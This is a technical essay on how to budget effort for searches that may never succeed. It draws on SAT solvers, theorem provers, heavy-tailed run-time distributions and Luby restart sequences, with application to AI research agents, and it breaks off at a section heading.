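# Budgeting Effort on Problems That May Be Unsolvable: Lessons from SAT Solvers and Theorem Provers for AI Research Agents

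## Search problems, running times and the meanings of "unsolvable"

A search problem asks for an object that meets a stated condition, such as a proof of a theorem or a set of values that makes a formula true. Computers have worked on such problems since the 1950s, and for most hard ones nobody can tell whether a search that has run for an hour will finish in the next minute, in the next century or never. Whoever runs the search still has to decide how much effort to put into it. Builders of logic solvers have studied that decision since the 1990s. It matters again now that people use AI systems to work on open conjectures, because every attempt costs money and no one knows in advance which conjectures the systems can resolve.

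### A search that must end and one that may not

The simplest setting is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula over variables that can each be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Setting a to true and b to false does this for "a and not b", but no choice works for "a and not a". A SAT solver is a program that answers such questions, typically by setting a variable, working out which other values that forces, and backing up when it reaches a contradiction. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a systematic search must eventually end. It could still take impractically long, since 64 variables already allow about 18 billion billion combinations.

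SAT can settle a textbook algebra question for groups of any given finite size, but checking one size at a time can't settle it for all groups. A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element (written 1) and an inverse for every element. If every element times itself gives 1, must x·y always equal y·x? For groups of exactly four elements, this is a SAT problem with one variable for each claim of the form "element i times element j is element k", 64 in all. The constraints are the group laws, the condition on squares, and the requirement that some pair of elements does not commute. No assignment of values satisfies them all, so no four-element group is a counterexample. Five elements need 125 variables and six need 216, and there are always larger groups left to check.

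First-order logic covers every size at once, because statements using "for every x" and "there exists a y" can apply to a domain of any size. *First-Order Theorem Proving and VAMPIRE*, by Kovács and Voronkov, uses this same group problem to introduce Vampire, a leading first-order theorem prover. Vampire assumes the opposite of the conjecture, that some a·b differs from b·a, and derives consequences until it finds a contradiction. Here it derives x·(x·y) = y and y·(x·y) = x, which together give x·y = y·x, contradicting the assumption. The run took 0.007 seconds. Vampire generated 203 formulas and the proof uses 26 of them, so even in this short run most of the formulas were not needed.

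Now suppose that x·x·x = 1 for every x. The conjecture looks similar but is false, and the smallest counterexample is a group with 27 elements, so there is no contradiction for Vampire to find. Kovács and Voronkov describe three possible outcomes in general: the prover finds a contradiction, it runs out of new consequences (which shows that no proof exists), or it goes on deriving formulas for ever. In practice an endless run stops when time or memory runs out, and the result is "unknown". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) gives the same outcomes for reasoning programs of every kind. Better engineering will not remove the "unknown", because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly report, for every first-order statement, whether it has a proof. Given unlimited time and memory, a prover like Vampire will find any proof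 that exists, but it has no general way to discover that none exists. This is why Kovács and Voronkov advise users always to set a time limit.

### Lean and language-model agents

A proof assistant checks a proof that someone else has found. The most important one for AI is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the current version, Lean 4, came out in 2021, and its users finished moving their large mathematical library to it in 2023. The user states a theorem in a formal language and writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands called tactics. Lean turns these into a single program, the proof term, and a small trusted component, the kernel, checks that term against the rules of logic. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that the kernel never receives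 the tactics, so how they were found doesn't affect the check. A program that checks a proposed solution in this way is a *verifier*. SAT has an even simpler verifier for "yes" answers, which puts the proposed values into the formula and checks whether it comes out true. A "no" answer needs its own certificate, which can be enormous.

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, and an agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a short loop with Lean as the tool. The model reads the proof state (what it may assume and what it still has to show), proposes a step, and receives the checker's result. An agent on a research problem may also write code or read papers, and all of this uses tokens, the word fragments that a model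 reads and writes. The agent is not guaranteed to finish, as a SAT solver is, or to eventually find a proof if one exists, as a prover is. It also makes mistakes, which a verifier can catch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that in an unsupervised run, nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, only the checker.

### Measuring effort

An *attempt* is one run of a solver or agent on one problem, lasting until it succeeds or something stops it. The *budget cap* is the most time, tokens or money that the attempt may use. An attempt that reaches the cap without success is *censored*, a term from survival statistics. We know only that success would have taken more than the cap. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses censoring for language-model agents. It records when an agent first makes a particular move, and treats an agent that has not made the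 move by step 20 as censored at that step.

A time limit can also change the search itself. Vampire adjusts its search to the limit, and Kovács and Voronkov give examples where it finds a proof in less than 5% of the time it needs without a limit. So a ten-minute attempt may differ from the first ten minutes of a longer one.

A *restart* stops an attempt and begins another on the same problem, and the *cutoff* is the amount of effort allowed before a restart. A *portfolio* is a set of different methods that share the effort. Restarts make sense because many solvers make some choices at random, so two attempts on the same formula can differ enormously in length.

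The *run-time distribution* describes that luck. It gives, for each level of effort t, the probability F(t) that an attempt has succeeded by then. The *hazard rate* is the chance of success in the next unit of effort, given no success so far. In steps of one hour it is

h(t) = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)].

A rising hazard rate favours continuing an attempt, while a falling one can favour restarting. If the rate is constant, an attempt that has run for a week has the same prospects as one that has just begun.

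The usual summary of an agent's results is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, pass@k is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred.

### One problem many times, or many problems once

People use "run-time distribution" both for the running times of a solver run many times on the same problem and for those of a solver run once on each of many problems. In *Learning Restart Strategies*, Gagliolo and Schmidhuber distinguish the two in a footnote, and warn that when problems differ widely, a restart rule fitted to the whole set will be suboptimal for each problem in it.

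Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a laboratory has 1,000 open problems. On 500 of them its agent has a 50% chance of success in every hour, on the other 500 it has a 1% chance in every hour, and nothing on the surface tells them apart. On each single problem the hazard rate is constant, so restarting cannot help. The laboratory makes one attempt per problem and sees this:

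| Hour | Easy problems unsolved at its start | Hard problems unsolved at its start | Pooled hazard rate in that hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 25.5% |
| 2 | 250 | 495 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 125 | 490 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 31 | 480 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 457 | 1.1% |

The pooled hazard rate drops by a factor of more than twenty because the easy problems leave the pool, not because any attempt becomes less likely to succeed. The last column therefore doesn't describe individual attempts, and restarting them all after hour three would gain nothing, because on a hard problem a new attempt and an old one each have a 1% chance of succeeding in the next hour. Discarding the censored attempts would also be misleading. With a cap of three hours, the successful attempts take 1.6 hours on average, while the true average over all the problems is 51 hours.

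The same numbers could instead describe different attempts at a single problem. Half of all attempts start well and have a 50% chance of success in every hour, and the other half take a wrong turn early and have only a 1% chance. The table is the same, with attempts in place of problems, but restarting now helps a great deal. An attempt left alone takes 51 hours on average, while restarting every hour solves the problem in about four.

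Running the agent twice on each problem, for an hour each time, distinguishes the two situations. If the difference lies between problems, both runs succeed on 12.5% of problems, because easy problems tend to be solved both times. If it lies between attempts, both runs succeed on only 6.5% (25.5% squared).

The falling column is useful for deciding when to switch to another problem. After nine hours without success, the odds are more than 450 to 1 that the problem is a hard one, while an hour on a fresh problem from the pool would have a 25.5% chance of success. But the pooled curve is a bad guide to whether to start again on the same problem.

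Statisticians have known about this trap since at least 1963. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, published that year and reprinted as Proschan (2000), examined air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jets. The pooled records suggested that the failure rate fell with time, but each aeroplane had a constant rate, and these rates differed between aeroplanes.

The same problem arises with AI agents, except that the rate in question is of failure rather than success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plots how often an agent completes a task against the time a human needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failing per human-minute fits the data well, and noted in a footnote that differences in difficulty between tasks would make the combined rate seem to fall. Later analyses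 did find a falling rate, and Ord accepted this in 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve cannot support that conclusion. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant failure rate but differed in difficulty, and a standard fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, where 1 means a constant rate and lower values mean a falling one. The repeated runs in METR's data, which Zhao also analysed, do not establish a falling rate for any model, and they suggest a rising rate for the five strongest models in the older release. The evidence for a rising rate depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with these data, including that runs in different batches are independent.

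Averages of pass@k hide the same thing. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that, on each of 128 mathematics problems, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over the whole set, it falls only as a power law, because a few problems with tiny success rates remain unsolved long after the rest are solved. A flattening average curve therefore doesn't show that further attempts on any particular problem are becoming less likely to succeed.

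### What "unsolvable" can mean

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds on a problem, a hundred attempts will all fail nine times out of ten. If the problem has no solution, they will always all fail. People call both kinds of problem "unsolvable", and the word also covers several other conditions that need quite different responses.

The statement may be false and disprovable. The conjecture about groups with x·x·x = 1 is an example. Searching for a proof is hopeless, but a search for a counterexample can succeed at 27 elements. Vampire has a mode that uses a SAT solver to look for finite counterexamples. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes this mode as useful for ending futile proof searches early when a small counterexample exists.

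Independent statements are worse. A statement is independent of a set of axioms when neither it nor its negation follows from them, so a search for a proof of either will fail, and all that can be proved is the independence itself. For example, "x·y = y·x for all x and y" is independent of the group laws, since it holds for the integers under addition but not for the reorderings of three objects. The most famous case is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of set theory, if those axioms are consistent.

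In other problems, the required object does not exist. For example, no four-element group has all squares equal to 1 and a pair of elements that don't commute. A SAT solver can prove this by exhausting the possibilities, and "none" is then a full answer. A program that only guesses multiplication tables and tests them would never prove it.

Some problems are badly posed. In Vampire's input language, capital letters stand for variables and small letters for fixed elements. If someone types mult(x,x) = e instead of mult(X,X) = e, the condition covers one particular element instead of all of them. Every group has such an element, the identity, so the theorem no longer follows and the prover can run all night. The opposite mistake, writing axioms that contradict each other, is more dangerous because such axioms prove everything. Vampire has a result label, ContradictoryAxioms, for when it detects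 them. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that Lean's kernel checks only the proof. The kernel therefore gives no protection against a wrong statement, and a valid proof can establish something other than what its author meant.

Finally, a solution may exist, but finding it may take this solver more computing resources than its owner has. This depends on the solver as much as the problem, so a better solver may succeed. Herbert Robbins, Alfred Tarski and many of Tarski's students failed to determine whether all Robbins algebras are Boolean, a question about three short equations. William McCune's prover EQP settled it in the 1990s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits much of that success to EQP's built-in handling of commutative and associative operations.

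When a proof search reaches its cap, the log reads "time limit expired" in every one of these cases.

### The four decisions

Anyone running such searches has to decide how long each attempt should run, when to restart it, which methods to mix and when to abandon the problem. The length of an attempt depends on the future hazard rate, the price of effort and the value of a solution. When to restart depends on how repeated attempts on the same problem behave, and short attempts can provide much of that information. Gagliolo and Schmidhuber report that even heavily censored samples suffice for choosing a near-optimal cutoff, because the expected running time with a given cutoff depends only on the early part of the distribution.

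A mix of methods helps when the methods fail on different problems, which is hard to predict. Vampire has more than 200 options, and Bártek and colleagues find its behaviour so chaotic that even experts often guess wrong about which settings suit a problem. Abandonment is the hardest of the four. It depends on which sense of "unsolvable" applies and on what else the money could buy. Short, censored attempts are good enough for choosing a cutoff, but they give very little information about either.

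## Quasigroup completion and heavy-tailed running times

In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their colleagues measured how much a solver's running time can vary by chance. They ran the same solver 10,000 times on one small puzzle. Half of the runs finished almost at once, while a few were still going after 100,000 times as much work.

### Filling in a Latin square

A Latin square of order N is an N-by-N grid in which each of N symbols appears exactly once in every row and column, like a finished sudoku without the boxes. Every such grid is the multiplication table of a quasigroup, which is similar to a group but need not be associative or have an identity element. In the quasigroup completion problem, some cells are already filled, and the task is to fill in the rest or show that this is impossible. It can be impossible even when no symbol repeats in any row or column. For example,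 if a 2-by-2 grid has 1 in the top left corner and 2 in the bottom right, the top right cell can hold neither symbol.

The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on every large grid. Its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the share of cells that are already filled. For orders up to about 20, the hardest grids have about 42% of their cells filled, which is where puzzles switch from almost all solvable to almost all unsolvable.

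Gomes, Selman and Crato published the first results in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search* (1997), and Gomes, Selman and colleagues gave the fullest account in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000). Their solver, built on a commercial library called Ilog, fills one cell at a time and crosses out the options that this excludes elsewhere. When a cell has no options left, the solver backtracks, undoing a recent choice and trying another. A rule of thumb picks the next cell, such as the one with the fewest remaining options. Several cells often tie, and the randomised version then picks one of them at random, whereas an ordinary program would take the first on its list. For solvers whose rule rarely produces a tie, the researchers treated all choices scoring within a chosen percentage of the best as equal. The solver can still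 cover the whole search space with these changes, so every run would finish eventually.

On a grid of order 11 with 30% of its cells filled, half of the 10,000 runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. As runs accumulated, the median settled at 1 backtrack, but the mean never settled because occasionally a new run needed more backtracks than all the earlier ones combined. Results were similar for a SAT solver on a school timetabling problem. It found a timetable within 1,000 backtracks in 80% of runs, but in 5% it had not found one after a million.

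Other researchers had already noticed "exceptionally hard" instances among otherwise easy ones. Many of these became easy when Gomes and colleagues added a little randomness to the solver, so the difficulty came from the combination of the instance and the solver's fixed choices. Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998) concluded in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* that a run of an ordinary deterministic solver is best understood as a single draw from a randomised one, so a run that hangs may be the result of bad luck. They also avoided the problem with the pooled hazard rate by running one instance many times, which kept differences between problems out of the data.

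### The power-law tail

A running time T has a heavy tail if, for large t,

P(T > t) ≈ C·t^(−α),

where C is a constant and α lies between 0 and 2. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. Doubling t multiplies the chance of still running by 2^(−α), however large t already is. Gomes and colleagues estimated α at 0.466 for the order-11 grid, which makes that factor 0.72. A run that has used 100,000 backtracks would then have a 72% chance of needing at least 100,000 more, and a run that has used a million would have the same chance of needing another million. The hazard rate is roughly α/t, so it keeps falling, whereas an exponential distribution has a constant one.

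The mean of T is the sum of P(T > t) over all t. If α is 1 or less, the terms shrink too slowly for the sum to converge, so the mean is infinite. The variance depends on a similar sum with an extra factor of t, so it is infinite for any α below 2. With α = 1.5 only the variance is infinite, and with α = 0.6 the mean is too. This is why the average in the experiment kept jumping.

To estimate α, one can take logarithms of both sides:

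log P(T > t) ≈ log C − α·log t.

On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −α, while an exponential tail bends sharply downwards. The researchers checked the plots by eye and then calculated α from the longest 30% or so of the runs. Some of those were censored, because they had stopped most experiments at a million backtracks. They therefore adapted a standard method, the Hill estimator, which in their version amounts to

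α ≈ r / [Σ ln(Xᵢ/X₀) + u·ln(X_max/X₀)].

Here X₀ is the run length at which the tail begins, the sum covers the r finished runs longer than X₀, X_max is the longest of those, and u is the number of censored runs. Each censored run counts as if it had lasted as long as the longest finished one. If the tail begins at 100 backtracks, three runs finish after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and a fourth never finishes, the formula gives α = 0.14. Discarding the fourth run would give 0.22, making the tail look lighter than it is.

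The estimates in the 2000 paper range from 0.102, for a code-compilation problem, to 0.670, for a planning problem. All are below 1, which is consistent with an infinite mean, although the true mean must be finite because a finite grid has a finite number of possibilities. The computer scientist Holger Hoos pointed this out before publication, so the paper calls the tails "truncated". It claims that the power law holds over several orders of magnitude, and that the point where it must end is usually too far away to matter.

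Some easy solvable instances had no heavy tail, and neither did any unsolvable instance the researchers tried. A run on an unsolvable grid has to rule out every possibility, so a lucky guess can't end it early, and the running times cluster much more closely. *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2024), in its review of earlier work, also describes the theory in terms of satisfiable formulas and the older type of backtracking solver.

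### How rare mistakes produce a power law

Suppose the solver puts a 3 in a cell that holds a different symbol in every solution compatible with its earlier choices. It may discover the mistake at once, or only after trying many ways of filling other cells. Until then it is searching a dead subtree, a part of the search space that contains no solution. *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions* (Gomes, Fernández and colleagues, 2005) showed that two properties of these subtrees are enough to produce a heavy tail. The chance of meeting a dead subtree of depth N falls exponentially, as B·e^(−bN), and the effort needed to search it grows exponentially, as k^N.

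A subtree costs more than t when k^N > t, that is, when N > ln t / ln k. Adding up the chances of all those depths gives

P(T > t) ≈ (B/b)·e^(−b·ln t / ln k) = (B/b)·t^(−b/ln k).

This is a power law with α = b/ln k. The true probability can be somewhat higher, because a run may enter several dead subtrees and the calculation counts only one.

Suppose, for example, that half of all runs contain no time-consuming mistake and take one step. Each extra level of depth is half as likely as the one before and takes four times as many steps.

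| Depth of dead subtree | Chance | Cost in steps | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/64 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 10 | 1/2,048 | 1,048,576 | 512 |

Here α is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5. Each level adds twice as much to the mean as the level before, so with unlimited depth the mean is infinite. If the search space is 20 levels deep, the mean is finite but more than a million steps, even though half of all runs take a single step. Restarting after every step reduces the mean to two steps. These results depend on both rates; if each level multiplied the cost by only 1.5, α would be 1.7 and the mean would be small.

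The 2005 paper tested the formula on small random constraint problems, running a simple backtracking solver at least 10,000 times on each instance with no cap. For one instance with 20 variables, the measured subtrees gave b = 0.408 and k = 4.832, which predicts α = 0.26, and the running times gave 0.27. For a second instance, the prediction was 0.439 and the measurement 0.443. This agreement is strong evidence for the mechanism in simple solvers, because the subtree data and the running times are separate measurements. Early errors in language-model reasoning might waste a lot of effort in a similar way, but we can't get the two rates for them from these experiments.

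As Gomes and colleagues added constraints to the random problems, the heavy tail disappeared. Deep dead subtrees were no longer exponentially rare, and nearly all runs became long. Yet some runs on the loosely constrained instances were longer than any on the tightly constrained ones, because the solver can prune little of a dead subtree that has few constraints. A single very long run is therefore poor evidence that a problem is hard.

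### Backdoors and the short runs

Dead subtrees explain the long runs. The short runs are just as odd, because a solver sometimes finishes a problem with thousands of variables after a handful of choices. On a logistics problem about moving packages between cities, 70% of runs took more than 100,000 backtracks, but about 2% took 200 or fewer.

Williams, Gomes and Selman, in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, explained such runs with sets of variables that they called backdoors. A set is a backdoor if at least one way of setting its variables lets the solver's fast routine for working out forced values complete the solution without further search. In a Latin square, a backdoor could be a few cells whose correct symbols leave only one option for each remaining cell in turn. A *strong* backdoor is a set for which the routine can settle the problem under every setting of the variables, so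 trying every setting can also prove that no solution exists.

Williams and colleagues recorded how few variables a randomised SAT solver called Satz-Rand had to set before the routine could solve the rest of the problem. On the logistics problem, 12 variables out of 6,783 were enough. Two quasigroup problems needed 14 of 1,235 and 15 of 1,597. Fourteen true/false variables have only 16,384 combinations, which a computer can try in moments.

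There are about 2 × 10³² ways to choose 14 variables from 1,235, so a solver relies on a rule of thumb to find the important ones. The run is short when the solver picks backdoor variables early and guesses their values correctly. If it has already made a fatal choice and then starts with unimportant variables, it can take an enormous amount of time trying different values for them. Restarting lets the solver try again to pick the backdoor variables early. Williams and colleagues proved that a restarting solver needs only polynomial time if the rule is good enough and the backdoor grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of variables.

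### What restarts achieved

*Bayes DistNet* (2020) credits Harvey with first showing, in 1995, the value of adding randomness and restarts to backtracking. Later work on heavy tails explained why restarts could help so much.

On a grid of order 20 with 5% of its cells filled, Gomes and colleagues allowed a total of 300 backtracks. A single uninterrupted run failed about 70% of the time. When they restarted the solver after every four backtracks, the failure rate fell to about 0.01%. Those 300 backtracks are enough for 75 short runs, so each must have had a success rate of only about 12%.

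Their proof that restarts remove the heavy tail takes one line. If a run succeeds within the cutoff c with probability F(c), and the runs are independent, then the chance that m runs in a row all fail is

(1 − F(c))^m.

This falls exponentially with m, whatever the tail of a single run looks like. The only requirement is that F(c) is above zero.

Restarts also sped up the search on practical problems, including some that the original solvers had not solved. The deterministic version of Satz needed 108 minutes for the logistics problem, while the randomised version with restarts averaged 95 seconds. On a circuit-design problem, the deterministic solver had found no solution in 24 hours, and the version with restarts averaged 165 seconds. With restarts, scheduling an 18-team sports league took about 22 hours, whereas the deterministic solver had found no schedule in 48 hours. The researchers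 chose the cutoffs for these runs by experiment, and a bad cutoff can lose most of the gain.

Randomisation and restarts helped little in other cases. On a block-stacking problem where Gomes and colleagues found no sign of a heavy tail, the two together cut the time only from 30 minutes to 23. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) reports that on a benchmark called Market Split, restarts slowed every search rule in the comparison.

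### Hoos's objection

A straight line on a log-log plot can be misleading if the data stop too soon. Hoos (1999), in *Heavy-Tailed Behaviour in Randomised Systematic Search Algorithms for SAT?*, repeated some of the measurements with Satz-Rand and let every run finish. The logistics problem, which Gomes and colleagues had listed among their heavy-tailed examples, showed no true heavy tail. Its curve had flat stretches, where almost no more runs finished despite the extra time, and then dropped steeply as the remaining runs finished. One flat stretch covered about three orders of magnitude in running time.

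Hoos concluded that the running times came from a mixture of several ordinary distributions. Some runs quickly reach a favourable part of the search space, while others spend a long time elsewhere first. On a formula made by joining two random ones, the curve followed a power law over about one order of magnitude, then fell faster. Hoos increased the sample from 250 runs to 10,000 to check that this was not due to chance, and the curve still fell faster. Mixtures with at most six components fitted the curves well, but Hoos adjusted them by hand, and a model with that many adjustable parts can fit many shapes.

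The objection is serious for the logistics problem and for any claim that heavy tails are universal. It is much weaker against the quasigroup results, because Hoos tested neither those grids nor the Ilog solver, and described the findings as "not entirely conclusive". Hoos also suspected that the two groups had used different settings for the amount of randomness. The uncapped runs of 2005 later showed power laws over several orders of magnitude in small constraint problems, so the pattern is real in at least some cases. But a fitted α is unreliable beyond the cap of the experiment that produced it. If the curve bends soon after the cap, extrapolation will exaggerate how many runs remain unfinished.

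The dispute has limited bearing on restarts. Hoos agreed that they make Satz-Rand more efficient, and argued that restarts need only what he called stagnation to help, meaning that at some point the chance of success rises more slowly than it would under an exponential distribution. The invented agent whose attempts start either well or badly has a mixture of running times that stagnates in this way, and restarts help it greatly even though it has no power-law tail.

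### Long tails in local search

A local-search solver has no search tree, so it can't get stuck in a dead subtree. It starts by guessing a value for every variable, then flips one variable at a time until the formula is true. The 2000 study ran such a solver on the logistics problem and found no heavy tail. This agrees with earlier work by Hoos, in which exponential distributions usually fitted local search well. If the distribution is exactly exponential, restarting makes no difference.

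Later measurements found running-time distributions with other shapes. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) studied a local-search solver on random formulas close to the boundary between solvable and unsolvable. The Weibull distribution, whose hazard rate can rise or fall, fit the running times for significantly more of the formulas than the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the running time follows a bell curve.

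Wörz and Lorenz (2021), in *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms*, studied how running time varies between versions of the same formula. They made 5,000 versions of each formula by adding random selections of clauses that already followed from it, which changes the search without changing the solutions. They then solved every version 100 times and recorded its average running time. The experiments took 80 years of processor time. A lognormal distribution fitted the averages extremely well across several kinds of problem and three solvers. The distribution describes variation between versions, not between runs of one version, so a restart here means drawing a new selection of clauses. In a longer study, *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) preferred the Johnson SB distribution, a relative of the lognormal with an upper limit. They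 proved that it holds approximately for one simple solver and found that it approaches the lognormal in their data. They also cite a study in which mixtures of Weibull distributions fitted modern clause-learning SAT solvers, which is closer to Hoos's account than to a single power law.

A lognormal distribution is *long-tailed*, meaning that for any fixed extra time y, the chance that a run lasts at least y longer approaches 1 as the run gets older. It isn't heavy-tailed in the sense used here, because its mean and variance are finite. Lorenz and Wörz proved that, under mild conditions, restarts lower the average running time of every long-tailed algorithm. Restarting at time t helps exactly when the expected remaining time of a run that has reached t is greater than the expected total time of a fresh run. In a long-tailed distribution, the expected remaining time eventually exceeds any fixed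 number, so if the mean for a fresh run is finite, restarting becomes better at some point. Restarting is also better if that mean is infinite.

That point may come too late to be useful. If running times are lognormal and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, restarting begins to help only after about ten times the median running time, and only about one run in a million lasts that long.

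## The Luby sequence: restarting without knowing the distribution

Gomes and colleagues found good cutoffs by experiment, which requires many runs on the same or similar problems. Someone with a single new problem has no such measurements. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman had already studied both situations in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). Las Vegas algorithms always give correct answers, but their running time is random. The paper gives the best cutoff when the run-time distribution is known, and a sequence of cutoffs that does nearly as well when it isn't.

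### The best fixed cutoff

Let T be the length of an uninterrupted run, and F(c) the probability that it succeeds within c units of effort. If every run gets the same cutoff c, the expected total effort is

E[min(T, c)] / F(c).

The numerator is the average length of a run, which ends at success or at the cutoff c, whichever comes first. Each run succeeds with probability F(c), so success takes 1/F(c) runs on average. The best cutoff minimizes this fraction.

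Suppose that a run succeeds after 1 unit with probability 0.1, and otherwise needs 1,000 units.

| Cutoff | Average cost of a run | Chance that a run succeeds | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 10% | 91 |
| 100 | 90.1 | 10% | 901 |
| 999 | 899.2 | 10% | 8,992 |
| None | 900.1 | 100% | 900 |

Restarting after every unit reduces the expected total from 900 units to 10. A cutoff of 999 units makes the expected total ten times as large as it is with no cutoff, because nine runs in ten stop one unit short of success.

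For someone who already knows F, the best strategy is to use the same cutoff for every run, even after several failures. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives a short argument for this. A failed run teaches them nothing new about F, so their situation is the same as at the start, and the cutoff that was best then is still best.

The argument assumes that restarts are unlimited and have no overhead. Under a deadline, each failed run leaves less time, so the best cutoff can change. *Optimal Schedules for Parallelizing Anytime Algorithms* (2011) makes the same point about a limited number of runs, and shows that a fixed overhead per restart calls for a longer cutoff. In the example, nine runs fail on average before one succeeds, so an overhead of 100 units per restart would add 900 units to the total and cancel the gain.

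### When restarting helps

If the hazard rate is a constant h, restarting doesn't change the expected total time. A run with cutoff c takes F(c)/h on average and succeeds with probability F(c), so the expected total is 1/h whatever the cutoff. If the hazard rate rises, restarting hurts, because it replaces a run with one that is less likely to finish soon. For example, if a run is equally likely to take any time between 50 and 100 units, it takes 75 on average, but a cutoff of 75 raises the expected total to 137.5. If the hazard rate falls throughout, restarting helps.

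Many distributions have a hazard rate that rises and falls. Setting the derivative of the expected total to zero gives a condition that the best cutoff c* must meet if the distribution is smooth:

h(c*) = F(c*) / E[min(T, c*)].

The right-hand side is the average number of successes per unit of effort from repeated restarting. A run is worth continuing while its hazard rate is above that figure. Once the rate falls below it, a fresh run is usually better, unless the rate will rise again soon enough to make the wait worthwhile.

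Some tests need less information. *Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (2020) compares the hazard rate with 1/μ, where μ is the mean length of an uninterrupted run. Very short cutoffs help if the rate at the start of a run is above 1/μ, and very long ones help if the rate eventually settles below it. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) gives a test that uses only the median and the mean. If the cutoff is the median m, half of all runs succeed, so the expected total length of the runs is at most 2m. Restarting therefore helps whenever the median is less than half the mean. The test can miss cases where restarts would help, including the example above, where the median is 1,000 and the mean is 900.

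Restarts may help too little to matter. For a lognormal distribution of run times, Lorenz found only a marginal gain when the standard deviation of the logarithm was below about 0.8. Above that, the gain grows quickly, because the mean run time without restarts rises steeply while the expected total time with the best cutoff levels off and then falls.

### A sequence for an unknown distribution

When F is unknown, the Luby sequence sets the cutoffs, in units of effort, at

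1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, …

Each extension repeats the sequence so far and then adds the next power of two, which here is 8. A program can also generate the sequence by counting up from 1 and listing, for each number, the powers of two that divide it, starting with 1. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. Each length gets 8 units of effort in total, so the sequence divides effort equally among the possible cutoffs.

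The proof relies on this equal division. Let c be the best cutoff, rounded up to a power of two. On average, success takes at most 1/F(c) runs of at least that length. By then the sequence has spent roughly c/F(c) units on runs of length c, and at most about twice as much on each shorter length. It has tried about log₂(c/F(c)) different lengths, so the total is roughly c/F(c) multiplied by that logarithm. The lowest possible expected total, ℓ, is within a small constant factor of c/F(c). The sequence's expected total is therefore at most a constant times ℓ·log ℓ.

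*Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (Scaman, 2023) restates the exact bound as 192ℓ(log₂ ℓ + 5). This bound can be extremely pessimistic. In the example, where ℓ is 10, it is nearly 16,000 units, but the Luby sequence takes about 17 on average.

No fixed sequence can avoid the logarithm for every distribution. Consider eleven possible distributions. In the first, a run succeeds after 1 unit with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise never finishes. In the second, it succeeds after 2 units with probability 1/512, and so on up to the last, where every run succeeds after 1,024 units. Someone who knew which distribution applied would need at most 1,024 units on average. Someone who didn't know would need a sequence with a good chance of success in all eleven cases. That requires one run of at least 1,024 units, two of at least 512, four of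 at least 256, and so on down to 1,024 runs of at least 1 unit. Even when long runs are counted towards the shorter requirements, the total is 6,144 units, or six times 1,024. Each doubling of the optimum adds 0.5 to that multiple. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that, for any fixed sequence, some distribution with optimum ℓ makes the expected total at least (1/8)·ℓ·log₂ ℓ.

That result concerns the worst distribution for each value of ℓ, so another sequence could do better on other distributions. If every run takes exactly 1,000 units to finish, the Luby sequence first uses 10,240 units on runs that are too short, about ten times the length needed. This multiple grows as the required length increases. Scaman designed a randomised sequence that keeps it below 23 for any run length.

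Doubling the cutoff after every failure is simpler, but it can perform very badly. Suppose that half of all runs succeed after 1 unit and the rest never finish. Restarting after every unit takes 2 units on average, and the Luby sequence takes 2.2. With doubling, each run is half as likely to be needed as the one before, but takes twice as long if it fails. Every failed run therefore adds the same amount to the expected total, making it infinite. Wu and van Beek proved in *On Universal Restart Strategies for Backtracking Search* that every geometric sequence (one that multiplies the cutoff by a constant factor greater than 1) has an infinite expected total for some distribution. A real backtracking solver always finishes eventually, so its expected total would be finite, but it could still be exponentially worse than the optimum. Geometric sequences with factors between 1 and 2 nonetheless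 often work well in practice.

### The length of a unit

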